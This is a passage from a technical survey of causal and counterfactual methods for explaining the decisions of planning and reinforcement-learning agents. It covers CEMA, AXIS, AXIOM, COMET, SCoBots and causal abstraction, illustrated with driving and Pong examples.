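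They also built a small environment full of misleading correlations, whose true causes they knew. Their method recovered 99.3 per cent of the causal dependencies. Attention weights without the statistical test recovered 90.0 per cent, and in StarCraft these weights produced chains in which the number of supply depots simply grew with time. These figures measure how well the program describes the game, not how well it describes the agent.

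### Modelling the calculation

Nashed and Goldman (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, model the calculation that produces the policy. Their planners use a *Markov decision process*, which describes a problem as a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. All of these can be variables in the causal model, as can the *value* of each state, which is the total reward expected from that state on. The model's equations are the ones the planner uses, so an engineer can change a variable and recompute to learn whether the planner's decision would have changed. The program identifies causes using an early version of Halpern and Pearl's definition.

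This gives four kinds of answer to why the car stayed behind the lorry. It stayed because of features of the scene (a van was 24 metres back and closing), because of a reward (it would have pulled out if the penalty for a collision were less than 50 points), because of a probability (it would have pulled out if the van were more than 99.5 per cent certain to brake), or because of the low value of the state that follows a crash. All four are true of the same decision, but the passenger would want to hear about the van, while the engineer tuning the planner would want to know the 50-point threshold.

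Nashed and Goldman give an example in which an explanation exposes a design error. A robot crosses a grid towards one of several goals and can stop for repairs on the way. When a repair cost the robot a point, the explanation for its turning left included the reward at one of the goals. When a repair earned 2 points, the explanation no longer included the goal's reward, because the robot now planned to repair itself repeatedly and never reach the goal.

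The number of combinations the method must check grows so fast that large problems need sampling and other shortcuts, which can miss causes. Questions about rewards and probabilities also require a planner whose calculation someone can write out in these terms. For questions about the scene, though, the method only needs to run the policy on altered inputs, so it could in principle work on a neural network that takes objects as its input.

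They also asked 189 people to watch three clips of a simulated car on a highway and rank seven explanations of what it did. Among explanations that used the same kind of information, people preferred those from the causal method to those from three older methods. In one clip, the car moved to the right. The older method's explanation was that the car was in the left lane. The causal method's explanation added that a collision in the left lane was an estimated 2 seconds away and that the right lane was empty. People also ranked explanations that cited the scene above those that cited rewards or probabilities, which fits Miller's finding that statistics satisfy people less than causes do. The rankings measure plausibility, so the argument that the explanations are faithful depends on how Nashed and Goldman built the model.

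### AXIOM

The methods so far start from variables that people have chosen. *AXIOM* (2025), a paper from the company VERSES and several universities, describes an agent that finds the objects for itself in the images of simple video games, and then consults its model of them before every move. AXIOM contains no neural network. It has four parts, each of which sorts data into clusters and adds a new cluster when something fits none of the old ones:

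1. **Objects.** Each pixel is five numbers, three for colour and two for position. AXIOM groups the pixels into blobs and treats each blob as an object with a position, a colour, a width and a height.
2. **Types.** It groups objects of similar colour and shape, so that what it learns about one car applies to the next.
3. **Motions.** It keeps a stock of simple movements, such as falling or bouncing. Each is a linear rule that turns an object's present state into its next one, and all objects share the stock.
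4. **Situations.** It clusters past moments by an object's type, position and velocity, the type of the nearest other object, the distance and direction to it, the action, the reward and the motion that followed.

The fourth part makes the predictions. For example, an AXIOM agent that has to cross a road may already have lost a point by being too close to a car. It then has a cluster that joins "car very near" with "lose a point". When the agent evaluates stepping out, the model simulates how the objects will move. If the simulated car comes close enough to match that cluster, the model predicts a lost point. "Predicting a collision" means only this here, and nobody had to program the idea of a collision. Every 500 frames, AXIOM also merges clusters where this improves its predictions, so a few separate misses can become the general rule that a ball at the bottom of the screen leads to a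 lost point.

For each object, AXIOM considers only the nearest neighbour within a set radius. If the lorry were 15 metres ahead and the van 24 metres behind, the prediction for the car itself would include the lorry and leave out the van, although the prediction for the van might still include the car. An explanation that didn't mention the van could then be faithful, and the fault would lie in the model.

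To choose a move, AXIOM draws up 512 plans, each a sequence of 32 actions, and simulates each plan three times. It scores a plan by adding up, over the 32 steps,

0.99^t × (expected reward + 0.1 × expected information),

where t is the number of steps ahead, so that later steps count slightly less. Expected information is how much the model stands to learn from what happens. The agent carries out the first action of the best plan and then plans again. (An equation in the main part of the paper has a minus sign before the information term. The planning algorithm adds it, which fits the paper's remark that the term encourages exploration.)

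An AXIOM agent can wait for a reason unrelated to danger. Suppose, ignoring the discount for later steps, that expected information has a weight of 0.1. Crossing now has an expected reward of 0.1, no predicted collision and an expected information of 1, so it scores 0.2. Waiting has no expected reward but an expected information of 3, because a vehicle of an unfamiliar type is about to pass, so it scores 0.3. The agent waits, and an observer would assume that it was avoiding a collision. That explanation is true only if the reward term determined the choice. An engineer can check by setting the information weight to zero and scoring the same plans again. In this example the agent would then cross, so it had waited to gain information. In other cases, the agent might wait only because of both a small predicted risk and a little expected information, and the risk would then be only part of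 the cause.

The table compares AXIOM with two deep-learning agents: BBF, which has no world model, and DreamerV3, which has one but does not divide it into objects. Each agent played ten games for 10,000 steps. The scores are averages over ten runs, and the last column is for a version of AXIOM without the information term.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM, reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
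| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

AXIOM had the highest average score of the three agents in six games and tied for the highest in two. Both rivals did better in Drive and in Cross, where the player must cross a road without being hit, although the paper's text claims that AXIOM at least matched them in every game. When the researchers fixed the distance at which objects interact, instead of having the agent learn it, AXIOM's scores rose to −18 in Cross and −22 in Drive, ahead of both rivals. AXIOM may therefore have done worse in these games largely because it had trouble learning this distance,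 which an explanation about collisions relies on.

The information term also lowered the score most in Cross, where the agent scored −7 without it and −68 with it. The two versions learned separately, so we can't tell from these totals why an agent stepped out at any particular moment. But they are a good reason not to assume that an agent in this game acts to avoid being hit. That assumption should become safer as the agent gains experience. The paper plots the change for Explode, where the expected information per step fell during training while the expected reward rose.

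The paper describes AXIOM's variables as directly interpretable and illustrates this with pictures from Impact. One shows the path the model predicts for the ball, and another maps where it predicts points will be gained or lost, with a red patch at the bottom of the screen where the player would miss. The pictures are easy to read, but the researchers did not test whether people who see them can predict the agent's moves. AXIOM's object types also don't always match the ones people use. A system like this could, for example, treat a repainted van as an unfamiliar kind of object. When the researchers changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, AXIOM created new types and had to relearn how they behave.

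### Recovering the rules of a game

A causal model can also describe the world accurately without describing the agent. In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) aimed to recover the exact rules of Atari games with a tool called COMET. It has access to the game's memory, the numbers from which the console draws each frame.

COMET starts with a recording of about 8,000 steps of a person playing. Software picks out the objects on the screen, and then *symbolic regression*, a search for short formulas that fit the data, links each object to the game's memory. It might find, for example, that the ball's height equals the number in one memory cell minus 14. COMET then searches for the rule by which that cell changes, perhaps by adding the number in a second cell at every step. It does the same for the second cell, and continues until it finds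 no new cells. ChatGPT then labels the cells based on their equations, and in this example it correctly labeled the second cell as the ball's vertical speed.

For Pong, a simple form of table tennis, and Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, COMET recovered most of the rules it looked for. In Freeway, it found that some cars move only every third or fourth frame. Dillies and colleagues checked the results by interfering with the game. For instance, when they set the cell for the ball's horizontal speed to zero, the ball moved straight up or down.

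COMET got one rule in Pong wrong. The game moves the opponent's paddle towards the ball, so the paddle goes down when the ball is below it. Because the paddle follows the ball closely, the two nearly always have the same vertical speed, and COMET learned the simpler rule that the paddle's speed equals the ball's. More recordings of ordinary play would hardly help, since both rules fit almost all of it. An intervention that placed the ball below the paddle but moving upwards would distinguish them, because COMET's rule would send the paddle up while the real game would send it down. Dillies and colleagues propose changing the ball's speed to see whether the paddle's movement directly depends on it, but they had not yet built such interventions into COMET.

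Perfect equations for Pong, like perfect equations for the road, would not explain the player's choices, because they take the player's action as an input and have no equation for it. Some trained Pong agents base their moves on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, but the rules of the game are the same for them as for a player who watches the ball.

A real road also has no memory to read. Dillies and colleagues reply that most agents do at least some of their learning in simulators, which do have memory to read, and that an exact model can serve as the target for models that agents learn from images. COMET could then help check whether an agent's forecast of a collision was right.

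### Attention to objects

AXIOM's games consist of flat shapes in single colours. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) presents STICA, a system for three-dimensional scenes seen from the agent's viewpoint, in which objects come in and out of sight. One neural network divides each image into slots, ideally one for each object, and a second predicts how the slots will change. The agent trains on these predictions. On eight tasks of reaching targets or pressing buttons among obstacles, STICA averaged 11.9 points, against 10.2 for DreamerV3, the next-best system.

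STICA's policy gives each slot a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to matter to the decision, and weights its attention to the slot accordingly. Nishimoto and Matsubara call this causality-aware, but explain that they mean dependency between parts of the input, not causality in the sense of causal inference. They present maps of the attention weights as a human-readable account of what guides the agent. When the task is to press a green button, the part of the system that estimates future reward attends only to that button, while the policy also attends somewhat to other objects.

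The maps look sensible, but they are weaker evidence than rerunning the policy with one object changed. An attention weight measures how much a slot contributes at one stage of the calculation, and later stages may cancel or override it. Yu and colleagues found that attention weights alone picked up false causes, though in a model of a game rather than a policy. Like AXIOM's pictures, STICA's maps don't explain why the agent made a particular move. Because STICA's policy takes objects as separate inputs, an engineer could delete one obstacle, run the policy again and see whether the agent still turns away.

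## Finding the causes worth reporting by simulating alternatives

Several changes to the planner's sum turned "stay" into "change lanes". Each points to a factor that helped keep the car in its lane, and a longer table would have shown more, but a passenger wants to hear only one or two. Some researchers choose which to report by simulating many variations on what happened and looking for the factors that tend to accompany the decision. They took the idea from a theory of how people choose causes.

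### How people choose

People say that lightning caused a forest fire and leave out the oxygen, though the fire needed both. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, explain this with the *counterfactual effect size model*. In this model, people imagine variants of the event that are likely in general and close to what happened, and favour the cause that correlates most strongly with the outcome across those variants. Oxygen is present in nearly all of them, whether or not there is a fire, so it correlates only weakly with the fire.

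To build a variant, the model considers each factor in turn. With probability s it keeps the factor as it actually was, and otherwise it redraws the factor at random according to how often it usually occurs. A factor that was present this time, and is present on a proportion p of occasions, therefore appears in a proportion s + (1 − s)p of the variants. Setting s to 0.73 fitted the experiments best.

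Suppose a car gets held up only when there is a slow lorry ahead and a van alongside. On this road there is a lorry ahead 40 per cent of the time and, independently, a van alongside 10 per cent of the time. Today both are there. The lorry appears in 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.4 = 0.84 of the variants and the van in 0.76. Across the variants, being held up correlates more strongly with the van (0.75) than with the lorry (0.58), so the model predicts that people will blame the van.

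The preference for the rarer cause reverses when either cause would have been enough. If either a van or a solid line is enough to keep the car in its lane, and the line is there 40 per cent of the time, the correlations are 0.36 for the van and 0.46 for the line. Earlier experiments that Quillien and Lucas reanalysed show the same reversal in people's judgements. A driver who sees both may therefore mention the line, even though the van is rarer.

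Correlation is a shortcut for calculating the effect size. The full definition uses interventions, switching the cause on and off in each variant and averaging the resulting changes in the outcome. The effect size is that average multiplied by the standard deviation of the cause and divided by that of the outcome. It equals the correlation only if nothing influences both the cause and the outcome, and the outcome doesn't influence the cause.

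Quillien and Lucas tested the model with games of chance, including one in which a player drew a ball from each of three urns and needed at least two coloured balls to win. The chances of drawing a coloured ball were 5, 50 and 95 per cent. When all three balls were coloured, people gave the 50 per cent urn the most credit, rating it 6.5 out of 9, against 5.5 for the 5 per cent urn and 5.1 for the 95 per cent urn. The model predicts this because in many variants the player gets a coloured ball from the 95 per cent urn but not from the 5 per cent urn, so the result depends on the 50 per cent urn. When the player missed at the 95 per cent urn and won with the other two, people gave the 5 per cent urn more credit than the 50 per cent urn. The rules and odds were the same in both cases, so what happened in the game must have shaped the alternatives people considered.

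In another experiment, a rival model based on whether a cause was necessary and sufficient matched the average ratings better, with a correlation of 0.98 against 0.80. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues asked 47 students about a more complicated system, the hormones of imaginary mice. The effect size model's correlation with the average choice of causes was about 0.95, but its correlation with individual students' choices averaged only 0.73. The model is therefore a fair guide to what people in general will find worth mentioning, but is less reliable for a particular passenger.

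The theory also assumes that people already know which factors are causes. If a program ranks factors by correlation without this information, its ranking may include some that aren't causes.

### CEMA

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to driving in a program called CEMA, which explains the decisions of IGP2, a planner for simulated cars. IGP2 uses each other vehicle's past movement to infer where it is probably going, assuming that its driver is rational. It then simulates sequences of manoeuvres and follows the one with the best score, which includes travel time, collisions and acceleration.

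In the main test case, the car is in the right-hand lane when another car cuts in front of it and slows down to turn right at a junction. The planner moves its own car to the left, and a passenger asks why. CEMA answers in six steps:

1. **Question.** A person codes the question by hand, giving the vehicle, the action and the tense. CEMA uses this to find when the action began and ended.
2. **Rewind.** CEMA goes back to a moment before the lane change. To study the other vehicles' influence it goes back further, to the start of whatever the car was doing before that.
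3. **Simulate.** It runs the scene forward 100 times. Each run draws a destination and a path for every other vehicle from IGP2's predictions, and the planner drives the car. CEMA records whether the car changed lanes and how the run scored.
4. **Rank what the others did.** It describes each vehicle with yes-or-no features, such as "decelerates" or "slower than us", separately for the time before and after the action began. A *logistic regression*, which estimates the chance of a yes-or-no outcome from several factors at once, then predicts the lane change from these features. Those with the largest weights count as the main causes.
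5. **Compare rewards.** It subtracts the average scores of the runs without the lane change from those of the runs with it. The largest difference counts as the purpose.
6. **Write.** A rule-based program turns the top results into a sentence.

IGP2 gives some paths a probability close to zero, so they might never come up in 100 runs. CEMA therefore adds 0.1 to each probability and rescales. Predictions of 98, 2 and 0 per cent become 83, 9 and 8 per cent.

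In the test case, CEMA answered, "It will decrease the time to goal." When asked why, it added that the other car would be slower, and then that it would decelerate and turn right. CEMA also reported that its own car would have gone straight if the other car had not cut in.

The team also described the scene to GPT-3.5, which replied that the car had most likely changed lanes "to avoid a potential collision". This explanation is just as plausible, but GPT-3.5 had no access to the planner. Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues (2022), in *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language*, had already studied the same scene with an earlier program, XAVI, which builds its explanations from the record of IGP2's search. When they varied the starting positions and speeds, XAVI reported in some runs that going straight would have made the journey slower, and in others, where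 the two cars started close together, it reported a likely collision. The correct reason depended on distances that the description given to GPT-3.5 didn't specify.

CEMA's causes agreed with explanations written by IGP2's designers in all four scenarios the team tested. When the team raised the number of vehicles in the main case to 20, which produced 180 features, CEMA still identified the same main causes. It also found them with far fewer than 100 simulations. The team then made the predictions about other vehicles steadily vaguer, until every path was almost equally likely, and the weights barely changed. This is good evidence that CEMA tolerates poor forecasts of other drivers. The experiment didn't test what would happen if the simulation misrepresented the planner, since IGP2 chose the car's manoeuvres throughout.

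### A car that holds back

In all four scenarios, CEMA gave travel time as the main reason for what the car did. The car behind the lorry is a harder case, because it stayed where it was to avoid danger.

Suppose CEMA simulates that scene 100 times. In 60 runs the van keeps coming and the car stays in its lane. In the other 40 the van drops back and the car overtakes. The van's speed predicts the decision perfectly, so CEMA correctly identifies the van as the cause. If the car were instead staying in its lane to take its exit, it would stay there in all 100 runs whatever the van did, and CEMA would not identify the van as the cause. In both cases, the method distinguishes the real cause from a rationalisation.

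The comparison of rewards works less well. A competent planner overtakes only when it is safe, so there may be no collisions in either group of runs. The largest difference is then in travel time, which counts against staying in the lane. CEMA would find that the van kept the car in its lane, but not that danger was the reason.

Gyevnar and colleagues model this comparison on randomised trials, but here the planner, rather than chance, decides which runs get the treatment, and it takes the danger into account. An engineer could avoid this problem by forcing the car to pull out in the 60 runs where the van keeps coming. If one van in ten fails to brake, about six of those runs will end in a collision. The problem affects XAVI less because a planner's search tries some bad manoeuvres before rejecting them, and XAVI uses those records too.

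### AXIS

A later system, AXIS, can force manoeuvres. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, replaced CEMA's fixed set of simulations with a language model that chooses its own experiments. It has four commands:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| add | Put in a new vehicle with a given start and destination |
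| remove | Run the scene without a given vehicle |
| whatif | Make a vehicle carry out a given manoeuvre from a given time |
| what | Report what a vehicle was doing at a given time |

The language model receives the passenger's question and a written description of the scene. It issues a command, and the simulator runs it and returns the results as text, including the car's scores. The language model then drafts an explanation and either issues another command or stops. After at most ten rounds, it writes a final answer from everything it has collected.

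The paper shows how this might work for the car that cut in. The language model first removes the other car, and its own car stays in its lane, which shows that the lane change depended on the other car. It then uses "whatif" to make its own car stay in lane with the other car present, and the scores for safety and efficiency fall. This second experiment shows what the lane change achieved, a comparison that CEMA can miss.

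Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios, each with up to five vehicles and up to three questions. Everyone drove rationally in five scenarios, another driver behaved irrationally in two, and some vehicles were hidden from view in three. Each of five language models ran the experiments and, as a baseline, also explained the scene from the written description alone.

Another language model, Claude 3.5, compared each explanation with one written by the researchers and rated its correctness from 1 to 5. It also used each explanation to predict the car's destination and next action.

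| Language model | Correctness, alone → AXIS | Destination predicted, alone → AXIS | Next action predicted, alone → AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

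The paper reports that correctness rose by at least 7.7 per cent for every model, and that accuracy in predicting the destination rose by at least 23 per cent for four of them. These increases are relative, so GPT-4.1's rise from 59 to 73 per cent counts as about 23 per cent. With no explanation, the judge correctly predicted the destination 56 per cent of the time and the next action 53 per cent of the time. So most of the explanations written without the simulator helped little or not at all in predicting the destination, and some seem to have made the predictions worse.

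The gains are probably smaller than they look. AXIS produces a draft in every round, and the table uses the one the judge scored highest for correctness and general quality combined, while the baseline had only one attempt. The best of several drafts would tend to beat a single one even if the experiments added nothing. Gyevnár and colleagues also plot the scores by round and report that drafts from individual rounds can beat the baseline, which is better evidence that the experiments help. But the accuracies have standard errors of around 10 percentage points, so a 14-point gain for one model could be chance.

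The judge often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, which a passenger might not want. It also predicted less accurately from the longer explanations by o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, although it rated those the most correct. Gyevnár and colleagues acknowledge that the study needs repeating with people.

AXIS did worst when the language model didn't test the actual cause. In one scenario, a car stops because a vehicle on the main road has stopped for no visible reason, which suggests that another vehicle is coming from behind a building. Although the researchers had told the language models that there might be hidden vehicles, the models either missed such causes or treated every other vehicle as hidden. When another driver behaved irrationally, the models mostly failed to account for it, and they never simulated irrational driving to see its effects. CEMA's random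 sampling is less sophisticated, but it doesn't require anyone to guess the cause first.

AXIS also does not check the final wording against the simulations. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 wrongly explained the cut-in case by saying that the other car had moved ahead, "creating space". With it, GPT-4.1 correctly identified the other car as the cause, but wrote that the lane change avoided "a potential conflict", which could mean a crash or a delay. In the 2025 preprint of the same paper, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the car changed lanes "exclusively" to avoid the other car. Removing one car from a simulation can show that it affected the decision, but cannot rule out other causes.

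### What the simulation has to contain

These methods explain the decisions of whatever drives the simulated car. If that is the real car's planner, there is good reason to think the explanation is faithful. An explanation based on a stand-in describes the stand-in's decisions, which may differ from the real planner's.

Suppose a manufacturer keeps its planner secret, and a researcher trains a network to imitate the car from recordings. The car always stays in its lane before its exit, but all the recordings near the exit come from rush hour, when the left lane is full. The network may therefore learn to stay in its lane because of the traffic. CEMA would then report that traffic kept the car in its lane. This would explain the network's behavior, but the real car would have stayed in its lane even without traffic.

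Gyevnar and colleagues allow CEMA to use a planner, a trained policy or a model learned from recorded data. They require the model to give some probability to realistic alternatives, and expect any reasonably expressive model to do so. This ensures that some simulations will contain a slow van, but not that the simulated car will respond as the real one would. They are stricter in their 2022 paper on XAVI, where they object to explaining a system with a model trained to imitate it, because this can distort the causes of its decisions. Even for XAVI, which follows the steps of the planner's search, they decline to claim complete faithfulness without a formal proof.

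Using the real planner doesn't solve the problem of correlation. When the other car cuts in, its destination determines both whether it slows down and whether it turns right, so most simulated runs contain both or neither. If the planner responded only to the slowing, "it is turning right" would still predict the lane change almost as well. Logistic regression can separate the effects of two features only if some runs contain one without the other. Quillien and Lucas treat correlation as a measure of causal strength only when nothing influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, as the destination does here.

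Other vehicles cause less confusion. IGP2 predicts each one's destination separately, so an irrelevant car's destination will correlate with the decision only by chance. This may be why CEMA performed so well with 20 vehicles.

CEMA can also report an effect as a cause. If the car speeds up after changing lanes, the other car becomes "slower than us", and that feature would then predict the lane change partly because the lane change led to it. CEMA reduces this risk by separating the time before the action from the time after it, but its answer about the slower car came from the later period. That answer was still sound, because the other car was braking in that scene.

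Interventions deal with both problems. AXIS's "whatif" command could make the other car brake without turning, if the simulator offers that manoeuvre. The XAVI paper suggests removing each vehicle in turn and planning again. It describes this as more robust than its own measure, but says it may take a lot of computation. Removing a van still fails to identify it as a cause when a solid line would have kept the car in its lane anyway.

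A cause can't stand out if it is the same in every simulation. CEMA varies what other vehicles do, so the solid line, the speed limit and the planner's penalty for collisions never appear in its ranking, even when the decision depends on them. To find the penalty's influence, an engineer would have to vary the penalty itself, as Nashed and Goldman's method does.

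## Whether the system's internal quantities mean what the words mean

An engineer who changes the van's speed or the penalty for a collision has a name for what she is changing, but the numbers inside a neural network have no names. If one of them rises whenever a van approaches fast, a developer may label it "collision risk". That label is a guess about what the number tracks and what the network does with it. Such guesses can be very wrong, as an example from the video game Pong shows.

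### The ball and the opponent's paddle

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to play Pong from the screen image against the game's built-in opponent. The networks scored 16.4 on average, compared with 14.6 for a human player. They then made *importance maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, the objects a sensible player would watch.

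Next they made the opponent's paddle invisible. The opponent kept playing and the ball was still visible, but the networks did no better than a player moving at random. They had been using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. The paddle follows the ball, and their heights had a correlation of 0.996 over 100,000 frames of play. The ball flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable indicator.

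An importance map shows that an object matters but not why. A network that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent can both produce a map with all three objects highlighted. In any ordinary match, the explanation "I moved up because the ball was high" would have been convincing, and the maps would have seemed to confirm it, even if the network was following the opponent. Maps of attention weights, such as STICA's, have the same limitation.

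Hiding the paddle is better evidence because it is an intervention, but it isn't conclusive. The networks had never seen a screen with only one paddle, and the unfamiliar picture might have made even a network that followed the ball play badly. Delfosse and colleagues report that another version of the test, in which the opponent stayed visible but stopped moving after each return, also cast doubt on the maps. The clearest evidence came from players whose rules a person could read.

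They built these players, called SCoBots, around a *concept bottleneck*, a stage that passes on only quantities with human names. A SCoBot starts from a list of objects and their positions, which the researchers took from the game's memory. Fixed formulas turn the list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to choose moves from these numbers, and a program then converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a move.

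The researchers traced the tree's path for one position in Pong and found that the move depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and hardly at all on the ball. They then deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new player. It did about as well as the old one in the normal game and could also play against an invisible opponent.

The first SCoBots had the ball and the opponent's paddle as separate, correctly named inputs, but still learned to follow the paddle instead of the ball. As long as the two moved together, following either one earned the same points, so the score didn't favour the ball. COMET made a similar error when it treated the paddle's speed as equal to the ball's. The names let a person see the fault in the SCoBots' tree and correct it by deleting one object, but that person still had to know that the ball was what mattered.

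In ordinary traffic, a vehicle close behind in the next lane is often one that would hit a car pulling out. A network could therefore learn to respond to closeness alone, and the explanation "because of a risk of collision" would still seem to fit almost everything it did.

### When a description is true of a network

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give three conditions for saying that something inside a system represents a property of the world. It must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and it must be able to misrepresent the property. The last condition accounts for false alarms, since a quantity can wrongly predict a collision only if it is about collisions.

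A number that follows the opponent's paddle might count as representing the ball under these conditions alone. It carries information about the ball's height, the network uses that information to return shots, and the number misstates the ball's height when the opponent stands still. Deciding whether the number represents the ball or the paddle requires a stricter test of what the network does.

*Causal abstraction* supplies one by treating both the network and a simpler account of it as structural causal models. The account is true of the network if changing an internal state has the effect that the account predicts for the matching variable. For a change i to the network and the corresponding change ω(i) to the account, this means that

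τ(network after i) = account after ω(i),

where τ translates the network's numbers into the account's terms. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as changing the account directly.

Suppose a network decides whether the car behind the lorry changes lanes, and a developer explains it as follows. The network computes whether there is a hazard, meaning that the van would close the gap within the 4 seconds a lane change takes. It separately detects whether the car's exit is near. The car stays in its lane if either is true. The developer adds that a particular group of numbers in the middle of the network represents whether there is a hazard.

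To test this with an *interchange intervention*, an engineer runs the network on one scene, the base, but replaces those numbers with the values they take in a second scene, the source. Everything else stays as it was in the base. Under a rival account, the same numbers represent only whether a vehicle is within 30 metres. The table shows the result expected under each account.

| Base scene | Source scene | If the numbers mean "hazard" | If they mean "within 30 metres" |
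|---|---|---|---|
| Van 60 m back, closing at 8 m/s; no exit | Van 24 m back, closing at 8 m/s | stay | stay |
| Van 60 m back, closing at 8 m/s; no exit | Van 24 m back, dropping back at 2 m/s | change lanes | stay |
| Van 60 m back, closing at 8 m/s; no exit | Van 40 m back, closing at 12 m/s | stay | change lanes |
| Van 24 m back, closing at 8 m/s; exit near | No van; no exit | stay | stay |

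The swap in the top row can't distinguish the accounts, and a test drawn from ordinary traffic might consist mostly of swaps like it. The slow van at 24 metres and the fast one at 40 metres can. The bottom row checks that the copied numbers represent only the hazard. The exit is still near, so the car should stay in its lane. If it changes lanes, the engineer has also copied information about the exit.

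*Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures how closely an account fits a system by *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps of internal values that turn out as the account predicts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example of a network that always answers correctly but fails some swaps when its parts are matched to the account's variables as its developers propose.

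Finding the right numbers to swap is hard because networks usually spread a quantity across many neurons. In one task, a network must decide whether two objects are the same, whether two others are the same, and whether those two answers agree. Geiger and colleagues recount that researchers found no group of neurons that matched the intermediate answers, but did find a match after rotating the axes along which they measured the neurons' activity. A program can search for such a rotation by adjusting it until the swaps produce the results the account predicts. This is useful, but it means the program is searching for whatever makes the account appear true.

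### When anything can match anything

If the program may use any mathematical transformation, not just a rotation, it can nearly always succeed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under a few assumptions a perfect match exists between any network and any account of how to do its task. They assume that the network does the task, that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that at every layer some state would produce any required output. (Two more technical assumptions concern the inputs and the room available in the network.)

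A flexible enough matching can then identify from a layer's numbers which scene the network received. It can compute "hazard", or anything else, from that scene and choose numbers that make the network give the predicted answer. The matching then performs the computation that the account attributes to the network.

In an experiment by Sutter and colleagues, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must supply "Juana". They tested the account that the model registers the order in which the names appear, and achieved an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent even on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

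One reply is to allow only simple matchings, such as rotations. In the same experiment, the accuracy of rotations rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only once training had finished, which suggests that the restricted test measures something real. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring simple matchings, and some small networks store information in ways that no rotation would reveal.

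Another reply is to test the matching on new cases. The flexible matching failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. Geiger and colleagues accept that even a contrived matching gives real control over the network, and therefore that the network implements the account. But they argue that a good explanation must also predict what the system will do in new situations. For example, if a child really compares pairs by sameness, she should be able to compare arrows after learning with shapes and faces.

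The demand for new cases is the better reply, because even a simple matching can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes matchings that combine a number the network doesn't use with one that it does.

Suppose one number in a driving network is +1 when it is raining and −1 when it is dry, and has no effect on lane changes. A second number controls lane changes, and the car stays in its lane when that number is above zero and changes lanes when it is below zero. In two scenes that differ only in the weather, the second number is −0.5, so the car changes lanes in both.

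Now suppose the program picks the sum of the two numbers as its match for "rain". The sum is −1.5 in the dry scene and 0.5 in the wet one. To give the dry scene the wet scene's sum, the swap adds 2, split equally between the two numbers. The deciding number rises from −0.5 to 0.5, and the car stays in its lane. The swap makes it look as if rain keeps the car there, though real rain makes no difference.

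Watching the car in real rain would expose this mistake, but such a mistake is harder to catch when the account also fits ordinary behaviour. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a case in the language model Llama 3.1 when it added two-digit numbers. On this account, the model registers whether to carry a one. Replacing the "carry" in 27 + 64 with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should therefore change the model's answer from 91 to 81. The swaps largely worked with a matching only slightly more flexible than a rotation. But when the researchers erased the part of the model's activity that the matching had identified, the model still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before.

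The erasure doesn't prove that the model never used the missing part, because networks can sometimes compensate for a loss. But it is good evidence that the swaps controlled the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. A driving network might also register the van's closing speed without using it for lane changes, and a matching that combined it with the number that does decide them could be mistaken for "hazard". An engineer can check for this by also erasing the supposed hazard and seeing whether the car's decisions get worse.

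### Inside driving networks

Researchers often look for a quantity with a *probe*, a small model trained to read the quantity from a network's activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the network uses it, or even that the network tracks that quantity rather than one correlated with it. For example, a probe could probably read the ball's height from a Pong network that tracks only the opponent's paddle, because the paddle follows the ball.

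*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies probes to three kinds of driving network: one that learned by copying human drivers, one that learned by reinforcement learning, and one that predicts the paths of several vehicles at once. The probes predicted where another vehicle would be 1 to 4 seconds later, on a grid of squares 12.5 metres wide. They did better with the networks' internal activity than with the raw inputs, so the networks had added something useful. The gains were mostly for simple movements such as driving straight, and a 12.5-metre square is too coarse to distinguish a collision from a near miss.

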